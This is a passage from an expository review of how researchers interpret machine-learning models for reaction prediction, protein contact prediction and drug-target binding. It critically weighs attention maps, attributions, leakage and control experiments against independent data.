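Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021), in *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, used their maps to decide what to test next. They studied the Molecular Transformer, which predicts the product of a reaction and was right about 90 per cent of the time on patent data. They used integrated gradients, with a baseline made of the dot that separates molecules in SMILES. Because nearly every atom matters for writing out a single product correctly, they applied the method to the difference in probability between two plausible products, to highlight what the model uses to choose between them. They compared the score of each group of atoms with the share it would get if the difference were spread evenly over the input.

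For an epoxidation in which the reagent could react with either of two double bonds, the scores highlighted the two methyl groups that chemists consider responsible for the outcome. The model also correctly predicted two further examples from the literature. This suggests that it had learned the rule, although two examples are limited evidence.

The Friedel–Crafts reaction, which attaches an acyl group to a benzene ring, gave a different result. Fluorine on the ring directs the new group to the para position. The model predicted this correctly, but the fluorine received hardly any attribution. If the prediction did not depend on the fluorine, replacing it with a meta-directing group should leave the prediction unchanged. Kovács and colleagues made several such replacements, and the model still incorrectly predicted the para product.

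They found a probable cause in the training data, where para products were so common that a model could reach 98 per cent accuracy on these reactions by always choosing para. To test this, they generated artificial reactions, trained new models on them and tested the models on equal numbers of para and meta products. A model trained on balanced data soon predicted both in equal proportions. With nine para reactions to every meta reaction, the bias shrank with longer training but did not disappear. At about a hundred to one, close to the ratio in the patents, the model never learned to predict a meta product. The architecture was the same each time, so the imbalance in the data was enough to cause the failure. A later section covers other tests in which researchers build the rule into the data themselves.

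The attributions were not fully reliable. In one of the altered molecules, the replacement group's score correctly favoured the meta product, but the model still predicted para. Across the examples, the scores did not correspond to the groups' directing effects. The firm evidence that the model had not learned the rule came from the altered molecules, which a chemist could have tried without an attribution map. The map was useful for choosing which group to change.

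Kovács and colleagues also looked for leakage and found that many test reactions closely resembled reactions in the training data. They made new splits in which no test product was very similar to a training product. With the strictest split, the Molecular Transformer's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 74.6 per cent, and the accuracy of a graph-based model by Coley and colleagues (2019) fell from 85.6 to 69.3 per cent. *A graph-convolutional neural network model for the prediction of chemical reactivity* describes the graph-based model as weighing variables in a way "qualitatively similar to that of a human". The new splits also put a wider range of reaction templates into the test set, so removing similar reactions may not explain the whole drop. Even so, much of the original accuracy may have come from recognising familiar molecules, and a plausible explanation of a prediction would not have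 revealed that.

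## Contacts between residues in protein language models

With proteins, as with reactions, researchers can check individual entries in an attention map against independent data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues* once they are in the chain. There are 20 common kinds, each with its own letter, so biologists write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does, and folding brings together residues that are far apart in the string. Two residues are in *contact* if they lie within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein (an angstrom is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Researchers usually leave out pairs fewer than six positions apart, since these are close together however the protein folds. A crystal structure shows which pairs are in contact, and an attention map has one entry for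 each pair, so researchers can compare attention weights with contacts pair by pair.

### Co-evolution

Biologists could predict contacts from sequences long before transformers, because residues that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 75. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 weakens the fold unless a second mutation reverses the charge at position 75. In related proteins from many species, these two positions therefore tend to have opposite charges, though which one is positive can vary. To find such pairs, researchers line up related sequences so that corresponding residues share a column, then look for columns that vary together.

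Correlation between two positions does not establish that their residues touch. If residue 75 touches both residue 20 and residue 130, then positions 20 and 130 may vary together without touching. Potts models fit a coupling strength for every pair of positions at once, which helps separate direct links from indirect ones. Gremlin, a widely used program that fits such models, needs a new alignment and fit for each protein family.

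A protein language model is a transformer trained on millions of unaligned protein sequences. Most of the models in this section were trained to predict hidden residues from the rest of the sequence, the same kind of task that RXNMapper was trained on. Contacts should help with this task. If residues 20 and 75 are in contact and residue 20 is hidden, the charge at position 75 narrows down what residue 20 can be. The training data contain no structures, so if attention links residues that are in contact, the model must have learned to do this from the sequences.

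### Strong attention weights in five models

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in five protein models. They ran 5,000 proteins through each model and kept only the attention weights above 0.3. For each head, they calculated the percentage of these weights that connected two residues in contact. They also calculated the percentage that pointed to a residue in a binding site, a place where a protein attaches to other molecules. The table gives the percentages.

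| Model | Heads | Contacts, best head | Binding sites, best head | Binding sites, average head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 144 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 55.7 | over 50 | 19.8 |
| ProtBert | 480 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 16.0 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 15.1 |
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 44.5 | 15.1 | 6.2 |

For comparison, only 1.3 per cent of all residue pairs are in contact, and 4.8 per cent of residues belong to a binding site. Vig and colleagues chose the heads in their illustrations by agreement with the known contacts and binding sites, so the illustrations show the best cases. However, they corrected their significance tests for the number of heads, and chance cannot explain a rise from 1.3 to 63 per cent, even in the best of 480 heads.

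A preference for nearby residues could be a confound, because the contact rate of 1.3 per cent covers all pairs, including those hundreds of positions apart, where contacts are rarer. The null model does not rule this out, because shuffling each residue's attention weights among all positions would also destroy any preference for nearby residues. The team had first tried networks with random parameters and networks trained on scrambled sequences, but neither produced any weights above 0.3, so there was nothing to score. They did not report a comparison between pairs the same distance apart along the chain.

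The binding-site result has a different possible confound. In TapeBert, head 6 of layer 11 places nearly half of its strong attention on binding sites. It places 64 per cent on residues that the cell chemically modifies after building the protein, although these make up only 0.8 per cent of positions. But it also places 83 per cent on cysteine, which accounts for 1.3 per cent of residues. Cysteines often hold metal ions and often undergo chemical modification, so a head that attended only to cysteines would also attend to many binding sites and modified residues. One could test whether the head does more than this by checking whether it attends more to cysteines in binding sites than to other cysteines.

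Vig and colleagues asked whether heads had just memorised particular amino acids. They found that amino acids that readily replace each other in evolution tend to receive attention from the same heads (the correlation with a standard substitution table was 0.73 for TapeBert and about zero after shuffling). This suggests that the heads reflect chemical similarity, but it does not show whether they attend to binding sites or to the residues that are common in them.

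The paper calls its analyses "purely associative" and says they do not explain the models' predictions. But *Explainability in transformer-based models*, a later review, presents the same pictures as examples of biological interpretability. The next section returns to binding sites, which researchers also use to judge the attention maps of drug models.

### Predicting contacts from a few heads

In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (2020), Rao, Meier and colleagues set a harder test by using attention to predict contacts in new proteins. They worked mainly with ESM-1b, a model with 660 heads. They first made each head's attention map symmetric, because contact has no direction. They then applied the average product correction, which subtracts from each pair's score the amount expected from the overall attention levels of its two residues. Without this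 correction, a residue with high attention weights everywhere would appear to be in contact with every other residue. Each pair then had 660 numbers, one per head, and a logistic regression combined them into a probability of contact. A penalty in the regression pushed unhelpful regression weights to zero, leaving 102 heads with nonzero weights.

The team fitted the regression on 20 proteins with known structures and tested it on 14,842 others. For a protein of *L* residues, they took the *L*/2 pairs with the highest predicted probability and calculated what percentage were true contacts. They did this separately for pairs at short, medium and long distances along the chain.

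| Method | 6–11 apart | 12–23 apart | 24 or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, using ESM-1b's training sequences | 23.0 | 27.9 | 43.1 |
| Gremlin, using the best available alignments | 26.7 | 33.3 | 52.2 |
| TAPE transformer, regression | 12.3 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| ProtBert-BFD, regression | 30.7 | 35.5 | 45.0 |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 23.4 | 27.6 | 38.1 |
| ESM-1b, average of ten heads | 30.1 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
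| ESM-1b, regression | 33.2 | 38.6 | 53.3 |

These figures largely answer the objection about distance. A protein of 300 residues has about 38,000 pairs that are at least 24 positions apart. If each residue has around two contacts at that range, about 300 of these pairs are in contact, or less than 1 per cent. A general preference for certain distances could not raise that share to 53 per cent. Rao and colleagues also inserted runs of alanine, a small amino acid, into 1,000 proteins. They could add up to 64 residues in the middle of a chain before the predictions became significantly worse. Heads that attended a fixed number of positions away should have failed, since the insertion changes the distance between every residue before it and every residue after it. Distance still matters for individual heads, since 104 of them were informative at only one range.

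The TAPE transformer, which Vig and colleagues call TapeBert, did much worse on this test than on theirs. In their test, its best head placed 44.7 per cent of its strong weights on contacts, but in this one only 14 per cent of its top long-range predictions were correct. This is probably because the earlier measure ignored weights below 0.3 and included any head with at least 100 strong weights across the 5,000 proteins, an average of one per 50 proteins. A head could therefore score well on the basis of a few strong weights that give little information about most of a protein's contacts.

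The regression was trained on known structures, but it is unlikely to have supplied the knowledge of contacts itself, because the same procedure with the same amount of labelled data gave weak results for the TAPE transformer and for a six-layer model (16.7 per cent at long range). With a single labelled protein, the ESM-1b regression reached 50.6 per cent at long range, although the result depended heavily on which protein was used. It reached 51.3 per cent when trained without structures, using Gremlin's strongest couplings in 20 families as stand-ins for true contacts.

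Most of the falsely predicted contacts lay within a few positions of a true one. In one protein, predictions that seemed far off matched contacts between two copies of the protein that join together. They were counted as wrong because the reference contacts came from a single copy.

Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2022) needed even fewer heads in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*. They ranked the 480 heads of ProtBert-BFD by how well each predicted contacts in 500 protein families, and averaged the best six. Across 748 families, the median precision for the top *L* pairs was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for a Potts model fitted separately to each family. The language model did better for families with fewer than 256 known sequences, where a Potts model has too little data.

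The paper also helps explain why contacts appear in attention. The softmax function tends to concentrate each residue's attention on a few others, and 80 per cent of residues in known structures have four contacts or fewer. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a simplified attention layer whose weights depend only on position, and showed that it becomes a Potts model in a certain limit. Trained on one family at a time, the layer reached a median of 0.46. An attention layer is therefore well suited to storing the couplings that biologists had been fitting for years.

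### The Categorical Jacobian

Attention weights show where information could flow, but not whether the output depends on that information. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence directly in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, using a method called the Categorical Jacobian. They applied it to ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b, in the following steps.

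1. Run the protein through the model. For each position *j*, the model gives a score to each of the 20 amino acids *b*. Call this score $f(x)_{j,b}$.
2. Replace the residue at position *i* with amino acid *a*, run the model again and record how every score changed:

$$J_{i,a,j,b}=f(x^{i\to a})_{j,b}-f(x)_{j,b}$$

3. Repeat this for every position and every amino acid. Each pair of positions now has a block of 20 × 20 changes.
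4. Subtract the averages from these changes and make them symmetric, so that the effect of *i* on *j* and the effect of *j* on *i* count together.
5. Reduce each block to one number, which is large if changing one residue strongly affects the scores at the other:

$$C_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}J_{i,a,j,b}^2}$$

6. Apply the average product correction and rank the pairs.

The method needs no known structures, but it is slow. A protein of 300 residues takes 5,700 runs, one for each of the 19 possible substitutions at each position, plus one for the original sequence. An ordinary gradient would take much less compute, but it worked less well because a very small change to the input barely affected ESM-2's output. Replacing the whole residue gave the most accurate contacts.

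Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins with the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. On average, 80 per cent of the top *L*/2 long-range pairs were true contacts. A linear co-evolution model fitted to each family's alignment reached 67 per cent, and ESM-2's own contact predictor, a supervised model trained on its attention maps, reached 87 per cent. The test favoured all three methods because each protein had more than 1,000 known relatives. It also used a looser definition of contact, 10 angstroms instead of 8.

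The Jacobian also allows a closer comparison with the older methods, because applying the same steps to a linear co-evolution model recovers that model's couplings exactly. For the strongest contacts, ESM-2's couplings resembled those of the linear model, and the resemblance increased with network size before levelling off. ESM-2 therefore seems to hold much the same kind of information as a family alignment, even though its input is a single sequence.

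### Stored motifs and folding physics

A real protein also folds from a single sequence, so some researchers asked whether these models had learned the physics of folding. Zhang and colleagues considered two alternatives. ESM-2 might store a separate co-evolution model for each protein family, or it might store smaller patterns for pairs of interacting fragments, which different families could share.

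Earlier work had found that ESM-2 does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, and Rao and colleagues had seen a similar, weaker trend in ESM-1b. These findings were already evidence against the idea that the models had learned the physics of proteins, because the physics of a chain does not depend on how many similar chains biologists have sequenced.

Zhang and colleagues added a test with shortened proteins. Cells can cut and join a gene's message in different ways, and some of the resulting versions, called isoforms, lack part of a folded region. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices. Losing them would expose water-repelling residues that normally lie inside the protein, so the remaining chain probably does not keep its usual shape. ESMFold, a structure predictor based on ESM-2, still predicted almost the same shape for this chain as it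 has in the full protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 angstroms. Many of the 18 isoforms they examined showed the same pattern. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, made the same mistake, so the problem is not specific to language models. The test's main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody has measured the isoforms' real structures.

Their other experiment examined how much of the sequence ESM-2 needs. They took two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein, hid everything else, and checked whether the attention-based predictor still found the contacts as they gradually revealed more residues. Revealing the residues next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing random ones. This suggests that ESM-2 does not have to recognise the whole protein, because if it did, the position of the revealed residues should not matter much.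 For segments close together in the chain, the predictor recovered the contacts in half of the pairs with about 16 extra residues on each outer side. For segments more than 100 residues apart, it needed about 30.

The contacts often appeared suddenly as residues were added. In a starch-binding protein called SusD, the predictor found no contact between two helices when 13 residues were visible on the outer side of each helix, but recovered the contact completely at 14. Of the pairs that recovered, 64 to 82 per cent, depending on their distance, showed a similar jump when one residue was added. Such jumps would be expected if the network recognises a pair of sequence motifs and retrieves the contact that usually goes with them. A physical calculation should not normally depend so sharply on one residue at the edge of a fragment.

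A rough calculation makes this kind of storage plausible. Zhang and colleagues estimate that full co-evolution models for 20,000 protein families would need 261 billion parameters, but storing only about four contacts per residue would need 4 billion. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters. The similarity between 3 and 4 billion could be a coincidence, since the estimate assumes that a network stores each coupling in its own parameter.

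The experiments support motifs over physics more strongly than they support motifs over whole families as the basis of ESM-2's contact predictions. Zhang and colleagues accept that ESM-2 might have identified the family from a continuous visible stretch of the sequence. They can still conclude that the network does not need the whole fold to predict a contact.

Even "evolutionary knowledge" is too broad a description of what these models have learned. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2025) built family trees of proteins from the distances between several models' internal vectors for those proteins. This method did no better than counting the positions at which two sequences differ. Measuring distances between vectors is only one way to extract information, so the models may contain more about ancestry than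 this test could find. But a model can predict contacts well without giving a usable account of how the proteins are related.

### Leakage and the choice of heads

Most of these tests used proteins that were already in public databases when the models were trained. The training data did not include the structures, but it may have included the same sequences or close relatives. This is a form of leakage, because a model that has memorised a protein family may appear to predict contacts in a new protein when it is recalling one from its training data.

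Thorstenson tried to remove this overlap in *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (June 2026). He started with 553 proteins whose structures entered a public benchmark in or after September 2022, later than the sequences used to train ESM-2. He discarded every protein that was at least 50 per cent identical, over most of its length, to a sequence in a large database. This left 56 proteins, of which 39 were long enough to test. He used ten of these to rank ESM-2's attention heads by how well they predicted contacts. He then averaged the maps of the best ten heads and tested the average on the other 29 proteins. The table shows the precision of the top *L*/2 long-range pairs for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, on these proteins and on 200 from the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues.

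| Method | Known structures needed to choose heads | Older benchmark, 200 proteins | New proteins, 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten selected heads | yes | 0.762 | 0.459 |
| Best single head | yes | 0.678 | 0.396 |
| Categorical Jacobian | no | 0.733 | 0.369 |
| Average of all heads in the last 30% of layers | no | not given | 0.303 |
| Average of all 660 heads | no | not given | 0.163 |

On the new proteins, the ten selected heads outperformed the Jacobian by 9 percentage points and needed one run of the model instead of thousands. They also outperformed it on three other models, by 6 to 9 points. All four comparisons used the same 29 proteins, so they are not independent confirmations. Rao and colleagues reported 49.4 per cent for a plain average of heads and 53.3 per cent for their regression, although Thorstenson states that they had found the average to be better. In Thorstenson's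 own test, with 50 labelled proteins for each method, the two were practically equal.

Both methods did far worse on the new proteins than on the older benchmark. The average of selected heads fell by 30 points and the Jacobian by 36. Thorstenson treats the fall as an upper limit on the effect of leakage, because the new proteins are also harder. Difficulty probably accounts for much of it. The older benchmark contains only proteins with more than 1,000 known relatives, whereas his filter removed every protein with a close relative in the database. Proteins with few relatives offer less co-evolution to learn from, even to a network that has memorised nothing. He also defined contact slightly differently for the two sets, using different carbon atoms to measure distance.

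Results on a third set also show how much difficulty can matter. On 14 especially hard targets from CASP14, a structure-prediction contest held in 2020, the selected heads reached only 0.166, even though ESM-2's training database dates from 2021 and could have contained those sequences. A Potts model would help to separate the effects of difficulty and memorisation, because it is fitted separately to each protein family and cannot have memorised the test proteins. If its score fell by a similar amount between the two benchmarks, most of the drop in the heads' score would be due to difficulty.

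The lower rows of the table show that averaging all 660 attention heads gives only a weak signal. Identifying the useful heads required proteins with known structures, although rankings based on three proteins picked nearly the same ten heads as rankings based on 50. This is a wider problem for attention maps, because the step would be impossible in a field with no known answers. Among the methods that need no labels, the Jacobian did best. The average over the last layers came closest to it, but that method relied on earlier labelled work that had found contact heads in those layers.

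As with RXNMapper, accuracy alone does not show that the network uses these heads in its predictions. Thorstenson found that the heads and the Jacobian agreed on many pairs and that combining them gave no reliable gain. Since the Jacobian measures effects on the output, this is indirect evidence that the heads reflect something the network uses. Ablating the ten heads would directly test whether the network uses them.

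He also tried a broader ablation, replacing the network's internal activity at a chosen layer with its average over many proteins. The Jacobian's precision fell from 0.733 to 0.605 when he did this at layer 16, and fell less at later layers. He concludes that the network builds up contact information gradually. However, according to the paper, the replacement covered every position. That should have erased all information about the protein and left the Jacobian with nothing to measure, so the procedure must have replaced less than the paper describes. Until it is clear what was replaced, the result is hard to interpret.

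The contact signal also largely disappeared in two ProGen2 models, which predict each residue from those before it, so their attention can only point backwards. In the larger model, the best head reached 0.193 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.678 for ESM-2. In the smaller model, tested on 50 proteins, the best head reached 0.033. A variant of the Jacobian that measures changes in the network's internal vectors did even worse on both models. One-directional training may be the cause, but the two models belong to one family and also differ from ESM-2 in their training data and design. ProGen2 may still encode information about contacts in a form that these methods do not detect.

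The contact signal in masked protein models is real. A few attention heads, chosen on a handful of proteins, predict contacts in thousands of others far better than chance, even when the training data contain no close relative. The headline figures overstated the signal's size because they came from the best heads or from well-studied families. The signal is useful for a natural protein with an ordinary fold, especially when there are too few relatives for a good alignment. It is much less reliable for an artificially shortened or redesigned protein, because the model can still confidently predict a contact that held throughout evolution but no longer forms. There is little sign that these models have learned the physics that produces protein structures, although they have learned a good deal about the structures themselves.

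## Binding sites in drug-target models

Most drugs act by attaching to a binding site on a protein, usually a pocket on its surface. Drug developers need to know whether a molecule binds its target protein and how strongly, but laboratories can test only a small fraction of the possible pairs. Drug–target models predict this from descriptions of the molecule and the protein. Some predict only whether the two bind, while others predict the strength, or *affinity*. Chemists often express affinity as a dissociation constant, $K_d$, the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have a drug attached, so a low $K_d$ means tight binding. Models usually predict its negative logarithm, which turns 10 nanomolar into 8 and 1 micromolar into 6.

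Many drug-target models receive only the drug's SMILES string and the protein's sequence. When such a model puts high attention weights on residues in the binding pocket, its developers often conclude that it has learned where the drug binds. Researchers can check this against crystal structures, commonly counting a residue as part of the binding site if it lies within 5 angstroms of the drug.

A binding site depends on two molecules, unlike a contact inside a protein. Vig and colleagues found attention on binding sites in protein models that had never been trained on drugs, so attention on the site does not by itself show that a model has learned anything about how the drug and the protein fit together.

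### Case studies of one to four complexes

Some recent papers support the claim with very few examples. In *Improving generalizability of drug–target binding prediction by pre-trained multi-view molecular representations*, Ouyang, Feng and colleagues (2025) illustrated the attention of their model, PMMR, with a single complex, the enzyme CDK2 with an inhibitor (Protein Data Bank entry 1AQ1). They highlighted the residues with the highest weights, taking as many as the real binding site contains. Among these, histidine 84 and glutamine 85 were in the site, but asparagine 136 to glycine 139 were not. In *MGF-DTA*, Ni, Wei and Zeng (2026) did the same for one other complex, 2Q8O, and named two residues that their model got right and one that it missed. Both teams write that attention makes it possible to "convert from black box mode to white box mode".

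Two correct residues are easy to get by luck. Suppose a protein has 300 residues, which is about the length of CDK2, and 20 of them form the binding site. If someone highlights 20 residues at random, the probability that exactly *k* of them are in the site is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{280}{20-k}}{\binom{300}{20}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to pick *k* residues from the site and the rest from outside it, and the denominator counts all ways to pick 20 residues. The formula gives 24 per cent for no hits and 37 per cent for one hit, which leaves 39 per cent for two or more. Three or more hits would occur in 14 per cent of such proteins. Someone who tried five proteins and printed the best picture would have a slightly better than even chance of showing at least three hits without any real signal. Neither team explains why it chose its example. PMMR's two hits are also neighbours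 in the chain, which makes them weaker evidence than two separate hits, because neighbouring residues are often in a site together and may receive similar weights.

The design of MGF-DTA rules out a stronger reading of its map, because the map for a given protein is the same for every drug. The model scores each residue from the residue's own vector, which contains no information about the drug, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The drug goes through a separate attention step, and the model combines the two only afterwards. PMMR has a similar limitation, although one of its three attention layers receives both the protein and the drug. Its published formula also scores each position separately. If the layer joins the two sequences end to end, as their different lengths suggest, the drug can change the size of the residues' weights but not their order.

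Such a map could still mark a pocket that many drugs share. Most kinase inhibitors occupy the pocket where the enzyme normally holds ATP, its source of phosphate. To test whether a map reflects the particular drug, one could compare the maps for two drugs that bind the same protein in different places. Dasatinib and asciminib both inhibit the kinase ABL1, but dasatinib binds in the ATP pocket and asciminib in a distant one. If the maps explain binding, they should differ between these two drugs.

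### Models that receive the pocket as input

Three other models take information about the pocket as input, so some agreement with the binding site is built in. *BindingSiteDTI* (Pan, Yin and colleagues, 2024) labels the pockets in the protein graph that the model receives. The paper shows four complexes and names one or two correctly highlighted residues in each, seven in all, but does not compare this result with chance. By default, the model keeps the top 30 per cent of the protein's substructures at each stage. If the pictures use a similar cutoff, a random selection would include about six residues of a 20-residue site.

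Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SP-DTI*, used the program CAVIAR to find pockets in proteins, divide them into subpockets and rank the pockets by how likely they are to bind a drug. Their model receives the subpockets and the ranks of their pockets. They examined attention in one complex, an HIV protease with its inhibitor, and added five random regions from unbound parts of the protein to the three subpockets CAVIAR had found. All three subpockets received more attention than any of the random regions. If the eight regions were ranked at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 56.

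The main alternative explanation is that the model only distinguished regions that looked like pockets from those that did not, which CAVIAR had already done. The model had trained on regions that CAVIAR selected as pockets, and the random regions had not passed that selection. A harder test would replace the random regions with real pockets on the same protein that the drug leaves empty, and would use CAVIAR's own ranking as a simple baseline for the attention weights. In an ablation that bears on faithfulness, Liu and colleagues removed the subpocket encoder, and the model's AUROC on a standard data set fell only from 0.931 to 0.923. The subpockets may help a little, but the predictions do not depend on them much.

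He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual modality feature fused neural network integrating binding site information*, averaged the attention weights of their model DMFF-DTA over two large data sets instead of examining single complexes. They found significantly higher weights in and around the binding site than elsewhere. But DMFF-DTA receives a graph of the region that contains the site, which the developers assemble from databases and predicted structures, and they think this input probably guides the attention. Their comparison within the region is more informative. They found no significant difference between the binding site itself and the wider binding range, so there is no sign that the model located the site more precisely than its input already did.

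### ICAN and 160 drug–protein pairs

Kurata and Tsukiyama (2022), in *ICAN*, counted hits across many proteins and compared the result with chance. They pointed out that developers of earlier attention models had offered a few successful examples without statistics. Their model predicts whether a drug binds a protein, using a layer of *cross-attention*, in which the elements of one molecule attend to those of the other. The model receives no information about binding pockets.

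Researchers found experimentally determined binding sites for 160 drug–protein pairs in their test data. For each pair, they took the 30 positions with the highest attention weights and counted how many were in the site. They then replaced the real site with the same number of randomly chosen residues, counted again, and repeated this 10,000 times.

| | Hits among the top 30 | Share of the top 30 |
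|---|---|---|
| Real binding sites | 2.02 | 6.7% |
| Random sites, average | 1.64 | 5.5% |

The average over 160 pairs had a standard deviation of 0.119 across the random runs. The real count is about 3.2 standard deviations above chance. If the random runs are a fair comparison, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Kurata and Tsukiyama concluded that the attention sites were "definitely related" to the binding sites.

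In practice, the relation between attention weights and binding sites is very weak. The proteins had about 29 binding-site residues on average, and the top 30 positions recovered about 7 per cent of them. A chemist who mutated all 30 residues to disrupt binding would hit about two in the site, compared with between one and two for a random choice. The top ten positions included about 0.5 binding-site residues, compared with 0.55 expected by chance. Any signal therefore comes from positions further down the ranking, but a reader looking at a shaded picture would notice the darkest residues first.

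The statistical result is also less secure than the z-score suggests. Kurata and Tsukiyama chose the cutoff of 30 after finding that it gave the highest score of several they compared. They also note that it is close to the average size of a site, which would have been a good reason to fix it in advance. Another problem is that the random sites in the null model were scattered over the protein, whereas real binding sites contain runs of neighbouring residues. ICAN splits proteins into frequently occurring fragments and gives every residue in a fragment the same weight, so a highlighted fragment that overlaps a run produces several hits at once. Hits in the null model came more independently, so the average varied less than it should have. Moving each real site along the chain as a block would have kept the runs intact.

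Kurata and Tsukiyama shifted the highlighted positions by one or two residues. Every shift lowered the score except a one-residue shift in one direction. They interpret this as attention to the site and its neighbours. It at least means that the map does not locate the site to the exact residue.

The way ICAN computes its weights may help explain the weak result. For each part of the protein, the softmax divides one unit of attention among the parts of the drug, so every part of the protein has the same total. A position ranks highly when its attention is concentrated on one part of the drug, which does not necessarily mean that the position matters much to the prediction. Kurata and Tsukiyama acknowledge that 28 of the 30 positions lie outside the binding site and that they do not know what the attention mainly responds to.

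### Predicting affinity without one of the partners

A model can only reveal how a drug and a protein interact if its predictions depend on both. But some drugs bind almost any kinase tightly and others bind hardly any, so a model can predict well from each drug's average affinity alone. Researchers can check for this by training a model on only the drug or only the protein and comparing it with a model that receives both. These tests are called ligand-only and protein-only controls, where *ligand* is the chemists' term for the small molecule.

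In *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions*, Libouban, Aci-Sèche and colleagues (2023) ran and collected such controls for models that receive three-dimensional structures of complexes. Most of these models were trained on PDBbind, a collection of complexes with measured affinities. Accuracy here is the correlation between predicted and measured affinities. It fell by the following amounts when the models received only the ligand as input.

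| Model | Fall in correlation without the protein |
|---|---|
| GraphBAR | 0.03 |
| OctSurf | 0.06 |
| Pafnucy | 0.12 |
| PointTransformer | 0.41 |

OctSurf reached 0.79 with the whole complex, 0.73 with the ligand alone and 0.65 with the protein alone. The usual test set makes it possible to score well with only the ligand or the protein. None of its complexes appears in the training data, but all of its proteins and about a third of its ligands do, in other combinations. DUD-E, a collection of active molecules and decoys, has a similar problem. Models trained on one part of it and tested on the rest reach an AUROC above 0.9 with or without the protein as input.

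Libouban and colleagues interpret a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the model understands the interaction better, but a model that only adds a protein score to a ligand score could also lose accuracy when either is missing. Suppose drug A has affinities of 8 for protein 1 and 5 for protein 2, and drug B has 6 and 7. Drug A binds more strongly to protein 1, and drug B to protein 2. No sum of a drug score and a protein score can reproduce this reversal, because the drug with the higher score would come out ahead on both proteins. A direct test of whether a model has learned the interaction would count how many such reversals it predicts correctly. The Davis data set, which pairs 68 drugs with 442 kinases, would suit this test much better than PDBbind, which rarely contains many drugs for one protein or many proteins for one drug.

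The same group found another reason for doubt when they varied the amount of protein around the ligand. Most drug-protein contacts fall within 6 angstroms, but Pafnucy did better with all residues within 10 angstroms. They suggest that the extra residues may help the model identify a familiar protein, though it may also be detecting real long-range effects.

### Scrambled proteins and scrambled drugs

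In *From Proteins to Ligands*, Gorantla, Kubincová and colleagues (2023) tested models that start from sequences and SMILES strings, as PMMR and MGF-DTA do. Their networks had no attention maps but used Davis and KIBA, another kinase collection that many attention models train on. One version of the network received the protein as a graph of residues linked by predicted contacts. The researchers compared contact maps from three prediction programs with an incorrect map, made by predicting the contacts of a random sequence of the same length.

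On KIBA, the incorrect map made almost no difference. The correlation with measured affinities was 0.81, compared with 0.81 or 0.82 for the others. On Davis, it fell from 0.82 to 0.79, a small but significant loss. Replacing each ligand with a random one from the same data set reduced the correlation by about 80 per cent on both.

Gorantla and colleagues gave a network only the 85 residues that line the binding pocket of each kinase, taken from a curated database. These residues should have been an excellent input if the network predicted affinity from the pocket. They performed slightly worse than an encoding of the full sequence by the protein language model ESM-1b on KIBA (0.77 against 0.81) and equally well on Davis. A random sequence performed comparably to both.

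The results of Gorantla and colleagues support the conclusion that the networks do not need correct information about a protein's structure or sequence, which is narrower than their own conclusion that protein features play hardly any role. In the test with incorrect contact maps, each residue kept its own chemical description, so the network could still distinguish the proteins. A random sequence can also identify a protein if that protein keeps the same sequence throughout. With random splits, nearly every test protein also appears in training, so identifying the protein is enough to learn that one kinase binds drugs more tightly than another. The random ligands were a harsher test if a drug could receive a different substitute each time, because the drug's identity was then lost as well. Giving every protein the same blank input would show how much the networks use protein identity.

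Ouyang and colleagues provide related evidence from tests of PMMR on Davis that held back whole drugs or whole proteins. They used the concordance index, which is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly by affinity. Guessing gives 0.5. PMMR scored 0.910 with a random split, 0.833 with unseen proteins, 0.794 with unseen drugs and 0.683 when both were new. On Davis, then, having seen the drug before matters more than having seen the protein.

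The pattern can reverse on other data. Liu and colleagues report that MolTrans, an earlier attention model, had an AUROC of 0.895 on a random split of BIOSNAP, 0.853 for unseen drugs and 0.770 for unseen proteins. Davis has only 68 drugs, so a new drug may resemble none of them, while a new kinase resembles hundreds in the training data. BIOSNAP has about 4,500 drugs, and its roughly 2,200 proteins are much more varied. The partner a model memorises therefore seems to depend partly on the data. In either case, an attention map from a random split may reflect how the model recognises a familiar molecule.

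### Attributions in models of three-dimensional complexes

In *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023) examined which parts of a complex determined a prediction. They trained six kinds of graph network, in which nodes represent atoms and edges represent connections within the ligand, connections within the protein, or interactions between the two. They scored the edges with EdgeSHAPer. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning*, a later study that also used the method, EdgeSHAPer estimates how much each edge raises or lowers the prediction by sampling Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP.

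The six networks relied heavily on memorised ligands but not on memorised proteins. For one of them, a graph convolutional network, Mastropietro and colleagues report these shares of the edges that determined predictions, along with the typical error.

| Complexes | Ligand edges | Interaction edges | Protein edges | Prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low affinity | 75.0% | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.735 |
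| Medium affinity | 64.2% | 27.0% | 8.8% | 0.531 |
| High affinity | 70.6% | 22.4% | 7.0% | 1.561 |
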